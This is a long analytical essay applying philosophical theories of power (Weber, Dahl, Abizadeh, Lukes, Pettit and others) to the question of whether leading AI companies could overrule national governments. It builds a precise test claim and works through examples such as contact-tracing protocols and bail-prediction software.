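# Power as an agent's capacity to determine outcomes, and its use in judging concentration of power by AI developers

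## What is being asked when AI developers are said to have too much power

In political theory and sociology, power is roughly the ability to make things happen or to get other people to do things. Scholars have argued for about a century over how to define it more precisely. Their debate now bears on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics and some of these companies' chief executives worry that the companies have too much power, or soon will. One testable version of this worry is that the leading AI company could come to overrule a national government.

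Even the claim that an AI company has too much power over a government has several meanings. Suppose a government plans to ban the release of powerful AI models without a licence, and the leading company opposes the plan. The company might release its next model without a licence, and regulators, courts and police might fail to stop it. It might persuade ministers to drop the bill. Ministers might also drop the bill without the company ever mentioning it, because the tax office and the hospitals run on the company's models and nobody wants trouble with the supplier. Or parliament might pass the law and the company might obey it, but remain richer than the state that regulates it. People describe all of these as too much power, but they need different evidence and different remedies.

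### Weber and Dahl

Most later writers start from the German sociologist Max Weber. The website Social Theory Applied gives his definition of power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship will be able to carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Force, money, law and charm all count as a basis. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees. The company that defies the licensing law and gets away with it has power in Weber's sense, while the rich company that obeys has shown none, at least on this matter.

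In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl offered a simpler formula, which Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, calls perhaps still the standard one: A has power over B insofar as A can make B act in ways that B otherwise would not. The test compares what B does with what B would have done without A. Successful lobbying passes, since the ministers would otherwise have gone ahead with the bill. Open defiance fits less well, because if the government keeps trying and failing to enforce its law, the company has had its way without getting the government to do anything new. Power is also harder to prove in the lobbying case than it looks, because ministers who had already lost interest in the bill would have dropped it anyway.

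Parietti objects that definitions of this kind are circular, since "can" already means "has the power to". This is a serious problem for defining power, but when judging a company, it matters more that the definitions leave the action unspecified. The claim "the company has power over the government" is incomplete until someone adds what the company can get the government to do. Parietti considers the philosopher John Searle's version better than Dahl's, partly because Searle ties power to a particular action and to what the power-holder intends.

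### Agents, relations and structures

Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about some type of outcome, whether or not the agent uses it. Power-over is one agent's capacity to control or substantially affect another agent's actions, options, interests or beliefs. A developer whose models can design new drugs has a power-to. If it can also make a health ministry buy those drugs on its terms, it has power over the ministry. Parietti argues that power-over is one kind of power-to, because power over somebody is always power to get something done or to prevent it.

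Theories of power differ in what they treat as basic.

- **The agential account** holds that power belongs to agents and consists in their capacity to bring about or prevent outcomes. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, puts it in terms of control: an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Agents here include organised groups such as unions, armies and states, so a company qualifies, and Abizadeh, in *The Grammar of Social Power*, counts what an agent can achieve with other people's help as well as against their resistance.
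- **The relational account** holds that power is at bottom something one party has over another. The philosopher Rainer Forst, whose view Gilabert discusses, defines it as A's capacity to motivate B to think or do what B otherwise would not have. A fortune is then no power at all until it can move somebody.
- **The structural account** holds that roles, rules, norms and economic arrangements themselves hold or distribute power, whatever any agent intends. The Encyclopedia of Political Theory (2010) describes one route to this view: if power can distort what people take their own interests to be, a theory that relies on their stated intentions will miss it.

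The case in which the ministers drop the bill unprompted is harder to judge. A structural theorist can say that the state's dependence on its supplier determined the outcome. An agential theorist will ask whether the company could have got the same result if the ministers had resisted. If it could not, the company may only have had what the political theorist Keith Dowding calls systematic luck, which is regularly getting what one wants because of one's social position, without having brought it about.

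### Unused power and concentrated power

An agent can have power without using it. Parietti recounts Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's 1962 objection that Dahl's approach detects power only where somebody visibly exercises it. An actor strong enough to keep a question off the agenda never has to win a vote on it. Later writers called equating power with its visible use the "exercise fallacy". Avoiding this fallacy makes the test claim harder to judge, because a lack of visible conflict between a company and a government may mean that the company is too weak to challenge the government, or that the government has learned not to challenge the company. Unused power can also matter morally, since on some theories a person is dominated merely by being subject to another's illegitimate power.

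"Concentration" adds a claim about distribution. Power is concentrated when few agents hold large capacities over many people or many important outcomes, so examining one company alone can't establish it. Shares of a resource are only suggestive. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, a list that doesn't include OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. People may therefore disagree about which AI company is leading, depending on whether they compare computing capacity or models.

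Concentration of power is also not the same as disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated access to AI still has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It also argues that spreading AI widely is not automatically safe, because dangerous capabilities may be harder to monitor and govern when they are widely held.

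### Definitions in current writing on AI

Much of the AI literature uses an idea of power developed for a different worry, that AI systems themselves might seize control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined that worry and defined power in a footnote as, roughly, anything that "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives" within the setting where they act. The definition is broad because Carlsmith argues that AI systems with quite different goals would share a reason to acquire power, so it has to cover whatever is useful for nearly any goal, such as money and computing capacity.

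Stead and Hobbs, writing about people and organisations, define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They say they borrow from Weber, but the word "including" loosens his definition, which makes resistance part of what power is. Under their definition, an actor who secures favoured outcomes that nobody opposes also has power.

These definitions can give opposite verdicts. A developer might have tens of billions of dollars in a country whose government cannot be bought and could seize the money at any time. It would have a great deal of power in Carlsmith's sense, because money helps with almost anything, but it would not have the power, in Stead and Hobbs's sense, to secure a law that the government opposes. A poor firm might instead have one loyal official who can reliably kill one particular bill. It would have power in Stead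 and Hobbs's sense, because it could secure an outcome it favours despite resistance, but little in Carlsmith's, because its hold on the official would be of little use to an agent with other aims. Evidence about a company's resources therefore bears directly on Carlsmith's kind of power and only indirectly on whether the company could overrule anyone.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes the idea of capacity. It defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. On this view, a company that raises the chance of a bill's defeat from 10% to 40% has some power over the result, even though it has not overruled parliament.

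Stead and Hobbs also define something much larger, which they call extreme AI-driven power concentration. It has three components:

1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, for instance because one company pulls ahead in software or because few actors have access to the hardware.
2. That actor uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The means may be political, economic or military, or may work through control over what people know and believe.
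3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Other researchers have begun to use the scheme. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how far language models help users who want to shift power, cites it as the definition of extreme concentration but does not measure the concentration that might follow from that help.

The second component requires the developer to use its power, so one that could disempower a majority but chose not to would fall outside the definition. The test claim requires only that a company *could* overrule a government. It is also narrower in scope, because a developer might come to overrule the government of a country of two million people and leave the majority of humanity much as it was. Extreme concentration need not involve overruling any government. Stead and Hobbs mention a developer that makes its systems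 widely available while capturing almost all of the economic benefit, and a government might welcome such a company. Whether the test claim is true therefore does not settle whether power is extremely concentrated.

### What company heads have said

The chief executives of two leading developers spoke publicly about concentrated power in 2026, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closer to the test claim. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked AI companies fourth among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, and non-democratic countries with large data centres. The companies have the data centres, the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. Amodei wrote that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He also described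 a quieter route to power, in which wealth becomes so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he pointed to the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases where companies grew powerful enough to capture the state or take on some of its functions.

Sam Altman of OpenAI described a different danger. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, Altman told staff in October that the AI race might end with one developer so far ahead that it could cut every rival off from advanced chips. He called that outcome "terrible". Such a developer would have power over its competitors, but that power would not necessarily extend to governments, which, unlike rival laboratories, have police, courts and armies.

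These men know their companies' plans better than outsiders do. They also have reasons to talk this way whether or not they are right, because warning that a product will be powerful makes it look impressive, and a chief executive who worries publicly may hope that regulators will trust him. Their statements are good evidence that the people in charge take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence that any company has the capacity or will get it.

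### The claim in full, and how to judge it

Gilabert lists fifteen questions to ask about any power, including who holds it, over whom, for what outcomes, to what degree, by what means and under what conditions. With these questions answered, the test claim is roughly that, within a stated number of years, the company with the most capable general AI models will be able to bring about an outcome that a particular national government is trying to prevent, or block one that it is trying to bring about. The company would have a high chance of success even if the government used its laws, courts, money and force.

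The choice of government matters a great deal, because the United States has far greater means than a small island state. The phrase about courts matters too, because a company that sues a ministry and wins has beaten one part of the state with the help of another, under the state's own rules. It would be odd to say that the company had overruled the state.

The most common mistake at this stage is to argue for one version of the claim with evidence for another, usually by listing a company's resources and concluding that it can defeat a government. A simple way to catch this is to ask whether the evidence would be any different if the government won every dispute with the company. The company could still have a record valuation or a billion users, so neither shows that it can defeat a government.

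The rest of the assessment goes in this order:

1. Work out which outcomes the company can bring about or block, alone and with the help it can count on.
2. Ask whom it has power over, and whether its gain is their loss.
3. Separate what the company brings about from what rules, markets and luck deliver to it.
4. Measure its capacities and compare them with those of others, including the government's.
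5. Apply the measure to developers as they are today, and find out who inside them decides.
6. Examine the forecasts in which advanced AI lets a developer do without the people whose cooperation it now needs.
7. Choose safeguards, knowing that each account of power recommends different ones.

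## Power as an agent's capacity to bring about outcomes

The test claim now names a company, a government and a disputed outcome, but "able to" can still mean several things. The company may be able to defeat the government in ordinary times, or only in the week after a cabinet has collapsed. It may also need help from a chip maker and a friendly foreign state. Defenders of the agential account have worked out which of these details a claim about power must include before we can judge whether it is true.

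### Ability and ableness

Much of that work goes back to the political theorist Peter Morriss and his book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). Morriss understood power as a capacity "to effect outcomes (states of affairs)", as quoted in *The Grammar of Social Power*. Power in this sense is an ability, which only agents have. In Gilabert's example, water has the power to dissolve sugar but not the ability, because it cannot choose to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats abilities as the kind of power that relates an agent to an action.

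Some writers use "power-to" more narrowly. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) mentions a version that covers only the ability of social groups to affect collective decisions. In that sense, a company shows power by defeating a bill but not by designing a new drug. The test claim concerns public decisions, so it is a claim about power in both senses, but in the narrower sense a developer's technical skill counts only when it affects collective decisions.

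Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. An ability is what an agent can do over some range of conditions, including conditions that do not currently hold. Ableness is what the agent can do given its actual opportunities. A pilot on a beach has the ability to fly an airliner but lacks the ableness, because there is no airliner there. Similarly, a company with superb lobbyists has the ability to sway a parliament but lacks the ableness while the parliament is in recess.

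Whether ableness or ability matters more depends on the decision. A ministry choosing a supplier for the next three months needs to know about the company's ableness. Someone drafting a law to last twenty years cares more about its ability, since the conditions that stop the company today may disappear. The test claim is a forecast of ableness, so it is also a forecast of conditions. A person can judge the company correctly and still be wrong about the claim because an election changed the government that opposed the company.

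Abilities also differ in the range of conditions under which they hold. One company might be able to defeat a bill only under a minority government and another under any government, so it would be misleading to say just that both can defeat bills. *Power, Capability and Ableness* (Dowding 2008) compares power to fragility. When people call an ordinary object fragile, they mean at everyday temperatures, whereas a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. Politics has no agreed set of normal conditions, so anyone who makes a claim about power has to state the conditions.

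### Power, its exercise and its resources

Morriss accused other writers of two errors. One is the exercise fallacy, which confuses having a power with exercising it. An agent can have a power without using it, so the fact that no AI company has ever beaten a government doesn't show that none can. The same error can also lead people to overestimate a company's power. If a company once got a bill withdrawn in the last week before an election, when ministers would have withdrawn almost anything, its success is weak evidence of what it could do in a normal year.

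The other error, known as the vehicle fallacy, equates power with the resources that give rise to it. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the capacity to make them drunk, since the same bottle can make one person drunk and barely affect another. Similarly, a developer's computing resources help to explain what it can do, but two developers with the same number of chips may be able to do very different things.

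Dowding thinks the second charge goes too far, because equating power with resources is no fallacy when resources are measured relative to what other people have. The power of money, for example, depends on its distribution. Forty billion dollars may buy up a year's supply of chips if the next-richest bidder has ten billion, but may buy none if that bidder has fifty. Dowding concludes that strategy is part of the concept of power, and his notes mention American state supreme courts, where each judge has the same resource, one vote. Decisions there go the way of the first voters more often when judges vote in order of seniority than in reverse or random order. Voting first seems to give senior judges more influence over the decision.

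Dowding's resources differ little from Morriss's abilities once a relational measure includes rivals' resources, the order of moves, and what each party expects of the others.

Dowding's *Rational Choice and Political Power*, first published in 1991, defines outcome power as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about. Social power is the special case in which the actor does this by deliberately changing other actors' incentive structure, meaning the benefits and drawbacks they see in their options. Threats, offers, commands and new information can all change it. For example, a company uses social power when it tells ministers it will close its local offices if the bill passes. If it instead ignores the law and keeps selling, it may be using only outcome power, since its success does not depend on changing any minister's mind.

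The word "deliberately" excludes the company that benefits because ministers are nervous for reasons of their own. Dowding attributes that benefit to systematic luck. The reason for excluding force from social power is less clear. *Automatic Authorities* treats Alice breaking Bob's arm as an exercise of power over Bob in its own right. Gilabert makes a similar objection to Forst's account, arguing that a dictator who throws a dissident into prison has power over the dissident even if nobody's reasoning changes. A developer that disabled a ministry's computers would stop the ministry from acting without changing any official's incentives, and an assessor who looked only for threats and offers would miss this use of power.

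### Abizadeh's formula

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Arash Abizadeh defines social power as an agent *v*'s ability, within a structural context *c*, to bring about outcomes *O* with help from some agents, *X*, and despite opposition from others, *Y*. Either *X* or *Y* may be empty. The structural context is roughly the set of social relations, rules and expectations within which everybody acts.

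In the licensing dispute, *v* is the company and *O* might be its unlicensed model staying on sale. *X* would include the firms that host the model and the customers who keep paying for it, and *Y* would include the regulator and the police. The context is a country where contracts are binding and officials mostly follow the law.

Abizadeh defends seven theses:

1. An agent's social power is a relation between the agent and outcomes, which makes it a power-to.
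2. Some social power is not power-over.
3. People think otherwise because they confuse power over others with power despite resistance.
4. Social power does not require a capacity to overcome resistance, because it includes what an agent can achieve with others' assistance.
5. Agents can have power with others through joint intentional action, strategic coordination or non-strategic coordination.
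6. The best analysis of agential social power has room for both assistance and resistance, as the formula does.
7. Power-over and power-with do not exclude each other, and each can be the basis of the other.

Like Parietti, Abizadeh treats power-over as a special case of power-to. An agent can also have power-to without power-over. For example, a hundred villagers can have the power to build a bridge together without any of them having to control the others.

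*Conversation analysis and power* quotes Pansardi's opposing view that power-to and power-over refer to the same social facts, because in both, someone's incentives change and an outcome follows. Pansardi could say that the villagers have a little power over one another because they give one another reasons to turn up. That is true, but if every exchange of reasons is power-over, the term no longer distinguishes what people fear when they talk about a company's power over a government.

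Abizadeh finds both conceptions in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), power is an agent's means of obtaining some future good. In the *Elements of Law* (1640), it is the excess of one person's power over another's, and equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. By the earlier definition, a company exactly as strong as the government would have no power, although it could still train models, hire thousands of people and construct buildings as long as the government did not try to stop it.

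Power over others and power despite resistance can each occur without the other. A religious leader whose followers gladly do whatever she asks has power over them but meets no resistance. The company that openly defies the licensing law overcomes resistance without having power over the police in Dahl's sense. In Abizadeh's view, Weber's definition led later writers to conflate the two.

A defender of Weber can reply that the resistance need not actually occur. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whose account *power and luck* (2012) discusses, understood power as an ability to overcome resistance if it arises. This answers the case of the religious leader if her followers would obey even when reluctant, but it does not answer every case. The conductor of an amateur orchestra can bring about a performance of a symphony, and whether the town hears it depends largely on her, but she could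 not keep a single violinist who wanted to leave. Abizadeh, drawing on Hannah Arendt's work, treats what people can do with others' assistance as power in its own right.

This dispute matters less for the test claim than it might seem, because a claim about overruling a government already includes resistance. People forget that the developer also needs assistance from chip makers, data-centre operators, electricity suppliers, staff and customers. Its power depends largely on which of them would keep dealing with it after the government told them to stop.

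Their help can take any of the forms that Abizadeh distinguishes. Two developers that agree to pull out of a country together are acting jointly. If each pulls out because it expects the other to, they are coordinating strategically. When a million customers keep using a banned model, each for private reasons, they help the company without anyone planning it, which is perhaps the closest case here to non-strategic coordination. Power with others can turn into power over somebody, as when workers form a union and can then make demands of their employer. Power over others can also turn into power with them. For example, a company with thousands of dependent business customers might get them to lobby beside it.

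### Kolodny's revision

In *Partners and Patients* (2023), a reply in the same journal issue, the philosopher Niko Kolodny objects, among other things, that the formula turns all agential power into social power. If nobody has to help or resist, a castaway who can crack coconuts alone on an island seems to satisfy the formula, even though that power is not social.

Kolodny proposes instead that an agent's social power with respect to an outcome is the capacity to bring it about with the assistance of some agents, thereby affecting others. He calls those others patients, the philosophical term for those whom an action affects. The castaway has no patients, so her power is not social. Kolodny's definition does not mention resistance, so it departs further from Weber's than Abizadeh's does.

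A remark in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) suggests a partial answer. For someone who lives among other people, even the power to lift a boulder is partly social, because it depends on others not being disposed to interfere, which may in turn depend on who owns what. This answer works within a society but not for the castaway, and Kolodny's correction seems right as an account of what makes power social.

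It also draws attention to people whom Abizadeh's formula can leave out. Suppose a developer gives every schoolchild in a country a free AI tutor, and parents, teachers and ministers all approve. Nobody resists, but the company is shaping how a generation learns, so there are very many patients, or people affected. Resistance is essential, however, to a claim that a developer can overrule a government. It is therefore sensible to keep Abizadeh's "despite" and also ask Kolodny's question about who is affected.

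### Hard cases

Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the agent wants. If a company lobbied against a licensing bill after ministers had already lost interest in it, the lobbying would show no power by this definition, because the bill would have failed anyway.

The word "otherwise" in Dahl's definition is a problem because it leaves the baseline unspecified. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formalizes the definition, with a baseline *T₀* for what happens by default and a quantity *ε* for the extent of A's power. A different baseline can give a different *ε*. If the baseline is that the company keeps quiet about this bill, the ministers' loss of interest counts against its power. But if the baseline is that the company never existed, the company may have caused that loss of interest.

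Abizadeh argues that an agent can have power to ensure an outcome that would have happened anyway. He imagines a farmer with a machine that can make rain on dry days but has no effect on days when rain is coming naturally. The farmer needs rain today and means to use the machine if necessary, but it rains by itself. In Abizadeh's view, the farmer had the power to ensure rain and even exercised it by standing ready, although she did not cause the rain. A company that prepares a campaign and shelves it when the bill collapses is in the same position. Calling this an exercise of power stretches the term, but a claim about what the company *can* do depends only on whether the campaign would have worked if the ministers had persisted.

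The farmer could not, however, ensure that she was the one who made it rain. Similarly, a company that wanted to be seen defeating the bill, as a warning to the next government, would not have achieved that. Gilabert accounts for such cases by letting an outcome include the process that leads to it. "The bill fails" and "the bill fails because the company opposed it" are then different outcomes, and a company may have power over one without the other.

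Abizadeh's test for unused power is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. This test alone is too easy to pass, since a company that favours tomorrow's sunrise would pass it. Agential power also requires that the outcome would come about through the agent's intentional actions.

Joint action causes a different difficulty. Abizadeh describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them could do it and none could do it alone, but all three push. The victim would have died without any one of them, so if power requires making the decisive difference, none of the three exercised any. Abizadeh prefers a test that also appears in legal writing on causation. On this test, a condition plays a causal role if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, provided that no other cause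 produces the outcome first. Each assassin is necessary to any pair that includes him, so each is a partial cause. Before they pushed, each had some power together with the others, but none on his own.

Three developers whose models run a government's services would be in a similar position to the assassins if any two could halt those services by withdrawing. No single company could overrule the government, so an assessor who examined them one at a time would report no problem. The assessor therefore has to state whether a claim about one company's power counts the other companies among its helpers.

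An agent may also have an ability that nobody knows about. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can make every turn of the dial needed to open it, but she cannot open it at will. Gilabert's definition requires that an agent be able to determine the outcome voluntarily, which suggests that she lacks the power to open the safe, although he allows that choices and intentions may be unconscious. A developer is in a similar position if its model could find a fatal flaw in the tax office's software but nobody has thought to ask it to.

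The practical solution is to include dates and the agent's knowledge in the conditions. Gilabert suggests separate times for the power and the outcome, so that a company can have the power in January to bring about something in June. For most purposes, the company already has the power if its engineers would find the flaw within a week of looking, but not if they would need ten years and a lot of luck.

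Causing an outcome by accident does not amount to power. Abizadeh takes from Morriss the example of a man who pulls out his wallet to give alms and gets robbed. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power. Abizadeh distinguishes between affecting what happens, which only means causing a change, and effecting it, which means accomplishing something one favours. A developer whose faulty update stops a country's pension payments has affected the country badly but has not shown any power over pensions.

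The same gesture would be an exercise of power if the man with the wallet were an undercover police officer trying to catch a known mugger, because he would be getting what he wanted. Similarly, once the developer's engineers understand how the faulty update did its damage and could repeat it, the company has a capacity it lacked on the day of the accident. After any such failure, an assessor should ask whether the company could now do it on purpose.

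An agent can also have power over effects it does not aim at. Abizadeh describes a devout tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives, though his subjects' well-being depends entirely on what he does. Abizadeh argues that the tyrant still exercises immense power over their lives because he favours his actions having their effects, whatever these turn out to be. A company could likewise have power over public administration without ever considering it.

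The farmer's machine can make rain but cannot prevent it. If power over the rain means determining *whether* it rains, as Gilabert's wording suggests, the farmer has only half of that power. A supplier to a government may well have the other half, a blocking capacity, which is the ability to prevent an outcome by withholding cooperation or by opposing it. For example, if a finance ministry cannot collect a new tax without a developer's software, the developer can block the tax, though it may be unable to introduce a tax of its own. Blocking an outcome is often easier than producing one, since a new policy depends on many people and a single failure may be enough to stop it.

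Defining power as the capacity to bring about outcomes covers the power to block as well as the power to enact, because blocking a tax can be described as producing the outcome "no new tax". But when the outcome is vague, such as "control tax policy", someone may show that a company can stop a tax and wrongly conclude that it can set taxes.

### The test claim in full form

A complete power claim fills five blanks: which agent, which outcome, with whose help, despite whom, and under what conditions. Dates, the agent's knowledge and any baseline belong with the conditions. The test claim might then read as follows:

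> By the end of 2029, the company with the most capable general AI models will be able to keep an unlicensed model on sale to the public in a particular country for at least a year, despite that country's regulator, courts and police. It will be able to do this in peacetime, with the help of its staff, its investors and data-centre operators abroad, but without the support of any other government.

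This may be true of some countries and false of others, and people could in principle find out which.

The blank for helpers needs the most care, because with enough help anyone can do anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a room in which everybody has absolute power, because each person could bring about any possible outcome with certainty, given how the others are disposed to behave. That power would be worth little to two people who wanted incompatible things. A company with friendly suppliers, loyal customers and helpful officials may look powerful in the same way until a dispute begins. An assessment of its power should therefore count only the helpers who would keep helping after the government told them to stop.

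Filling in the blanks can also dissolve a disagreement. Imagine a security adviser who says that an AI company could overrule the government of a small country, and a constitutional lawyer who says that this is nonsense. Asked to complete their claims, they might answer like this:

| | The security adviser | The constitutional lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whichever company leads in 2029 | The company that leads today |
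| Outcome | Residents can still use a banned model a year after the ban | Parliament repeals the ban |
| With whose help | Foreign data centres and residents who evade the ban | The company's own staff and paid lobbyists |
| Despite whom | A regulator with forty employees | Ministers, courts and police acting together |
| Conditions | An ordinary year in which the police have other priorities | A government that treats the matter as an emergency |

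The lawyer and the adviser can both be right. A small state may fail to keep a banned model off its residents' phones, while the company that makes the model fails to change a single vote in parliament. When two people agree on all the facts they can think of and still disagree about who has power, they may be misunderstanding each other in this way. It helps to ask each of them what event would prove them wrong. The lawyer would concede if parliament repealed the ban under pressure, and the adviser would concede if the model became unobtainable, but neither event would settle the other's claim.

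They may still disagree about which version deserves attention, because the answer depends on what they want to know. Abizadeh mentions three purposes a concept of power can serve: finding out whom it would be useful to have power over, assigning responsibility and blame, and judging social arrangements by how they distribute power. The adviser's version suits a regulator deciding whether enforcement is worth the money, and the lawyer's suits a citizen who wants to know whether parliament still makes the law.

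## Power over other people, and when a developer's gain is their loss

Suppose the security adviser is right, and residents can still use a banned model a year after the ban. The company has gained the capacity to keep its model in use despite a ban, and the regulator has lost its capacity to keep models off the market. The residents have kept a product they like, although as voters they now have a parliament that cannot enforce its bans. One event can therefore make some people stronger and others weaker, and the same person can gain in one way and lose in another. Anyone who complains that the company has become too powerful should be able to say who has lost something and what it is.

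### The relational account at its strongest

Defenders of the relational account think that nobody can answer that question by listing the company's capacities. According to Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, social psychologists mostly agree with them. A standard version in that field explains power by dependence: one party has power over another if the second needs things from the first that it cannot get elsewhere. For example, if only one developer's model can process a country's tax returns, that developer has power over the tax office. When a rival releases an equally good model, this power falls even though the first developer's staff, chips and software haven't changed, so someone studying only that developer would miss the change.

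An agential theorist can reply that the existence of a rival is one of the conditions on the developer's ability, so a complete claim would mention it. That is fair, but in *Automatic Authorities* the philosopher Seth Lazar also gives a moral argument for looking at relations. Lazar thinks power-to matters, but that we can treat it as part of the familiar question of how to share the benefits and burdens of living in a society. If AI lets rich people win lawsuits and leaves poor people where they were, a theory of fair distribution can already explain what is wrong.

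Power-over raises objections that remain even when the benefits are fairly shared. It can restrict people's freedom, and it puts two parties in an unequal relation however well the stronger one behaves. If a few people set the terms on which everybody lives, the rest are not governing themselves. Good results may outweigh these objections, but in Lazar's view they don't fully answer them unless the right people also use the power and follow proper procedures.

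Lazar gives an example that comes close to the test claim. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted to use phones to help trace infected people's contacts. The apps seemed likely to work best if they fed data to human contact tracers, but that could have created a central database of who had met whom. To run well on Android phones and iPhones, an app had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not support manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance between privacy and public health; the objection is that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic states. The decision was narrow and nobody broke a law, but a government that preferred the other design could not get a version that worked well.

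The relational account is hard to apply as a general theory of power because some parties have no relationship. Pratto asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec ruler. He could hire an army and she can fly in an aeroplane, but they never dealt with each other, so a purely relational theory cannot compare them. She also finds it contradictory that such theories treat power both as freedom from relationships and as something people gain through them. She proposes measuring power by how far a party's capacities and surroundings together let it meet its goals.

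Pratto seems right that power is not always a relation, but her puzzle is only a minor problem for the relational account of power between a company and a government, because the two deal with each other. Even if power over others is only one kind of power to determine outcomes, as Abizadeh argues, an assessor still has to look at the weaker party's alternatives.

### Ways of having power over someone, and how much

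According to Lazar, A can have power over B in three ways. A can affect B's interests directly, as an agency does when it uses AI to decide who gets a visa or public housing. A can change B's options. For example, a lender's software can disable a leased car after a missed payment, and a developer can make its model refuse a type of request from every user. A can also influence B's beliefs and desires. Lazar cites research in which people who wrote with the help of a politically opinionated language model shifted their opinions.

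A government will notice some of these sooner than others. A ministry will know within minutes if a supplier cuts off its computers, but it may never notice if the assistant that drafts its briefing notes leans slightly towards the supplier's view of regulation.

Lazar also proposes three measures of A's power over others. Degree is how large and how robust the effects on B are. Scope is how much of B's life, or how many of B's choices, A can affect. Concentration is how many people A has such power over. Power can be high on one measure and low on another. A company that can shift each voter's probability of choosing a candidate by a fraction of one per cent has almost no power over any particular voter, but it may be able to decide an election if the electorate is evenly divided.

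COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is a similar real case. Lazar points out that in the past nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. The choice affects only one kind of decision, but it affects thousands of defendants. So it can be true but misleading to say that a company has little power over any one person.

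### Lukes's three dimensions

Influence over beliefs is especially hard to assess, because a government that has come to agree with a company will not be in dispute with it. The sociologist Steven Lukes built a theory of power around this problem in 1974. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) reprints the original essay with new chapters that defend it and correct some of its mistakes.

Dahl studied the first dimension. In the 1950s, C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had argued that small elites ran the United States and its cities. Dahl replied that a proper test required a well-defined elite, a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences conflicted with other people's, and evidence that it regularly won. In New Haven, he looked at urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. He counted whose proposals succeeded and who vetoed other people's, and found that different groups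 won on different issues. An assessor could do the same for AI companies by listing their open disputes with governments and counting how many they won.

The second dimension is control of the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz accused Dahl of missing. When critics pressed them, they conceded that a researcher must be able to find some conflict, even a hidden one. In the licensing case, the researcher might find civil servants who drafted the bill and resent having had to shelve it.

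Lukes thought this view was too narrow, because power can also prevent grievances from arising. In this third dimension of power, the powerful shape people's perceptions and preferences so that they accept their place in the existing order. If officials and voters learned most of what they know about AI regulation from one company's assistant, and came to think licensing was pointless, nobody would draft a licensing bill or resent the lack of one.

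Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, had a good objection to theories of this kind. If analysts may decide what people's real interests are, they can treat any disagreement with them as false consciousness, and no evidence could refute the theory. Yet some voters will have considered licensing carefully and decided it is pointless. Lukes also considers a rival explanation of consent, which he takes from the political scientist Adam Przeworski: delusions do not last on a mass scale, so people who keep consenting must be getting something out of it. Lukes accepts this as a large part of the explanation, but not all of it.

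Researchers could test the claim by checking whether people's views of licensing changed after they began to use the assistant, and whether views changed less among similar people who used a different company's assistant. Without evidence like this, a claim about the third dimension remains a suspicion.

In 1974, Lukes, a leading theorist of hidden power, said that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests. By 2005 he considered this definition a mistake. He accepted that power is a capacity, and added that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others, so a powerful agent does not always leave somebody worse off. In his later view, domination, the subject of the original essay, is only one kind of power.

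### Pettit on power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can lose something important even if a powerful agent never acts. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates people in a choice when it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about the government but chooses not to, so the worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission.

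Pettit calls such power arbitrary, by which he means unchecked rather than bad. An assessor can therefore treat domination partly as a factual question about what would stop the company if it decided to interfere. A court order might stop it, but a published promise would not, because the company can withdraw it. Pettit doesn't require complete legal protection, because he accepts that social norms or the prospect of being ostracised can restrain the powerful well enough in some cases. His standard is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

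In this tradition only agents can dominate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these agents can be groups, so a company can dominate people. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies and their algorithms, and recommends giving individuals some reciprocal control over both.

Kolodny is more concerned with subordination, meaning one natural person's inferiority to another in a relationship they actually experience. A company cannot subordinate anyone in this sense, though its chief executive perhaps could. On Pettit's account, a company may dominate even a pensioner who has never heard of it. Pettit's idea is therefore more useful for the test claim, because people may depend on a company's capacities without being able to see them.

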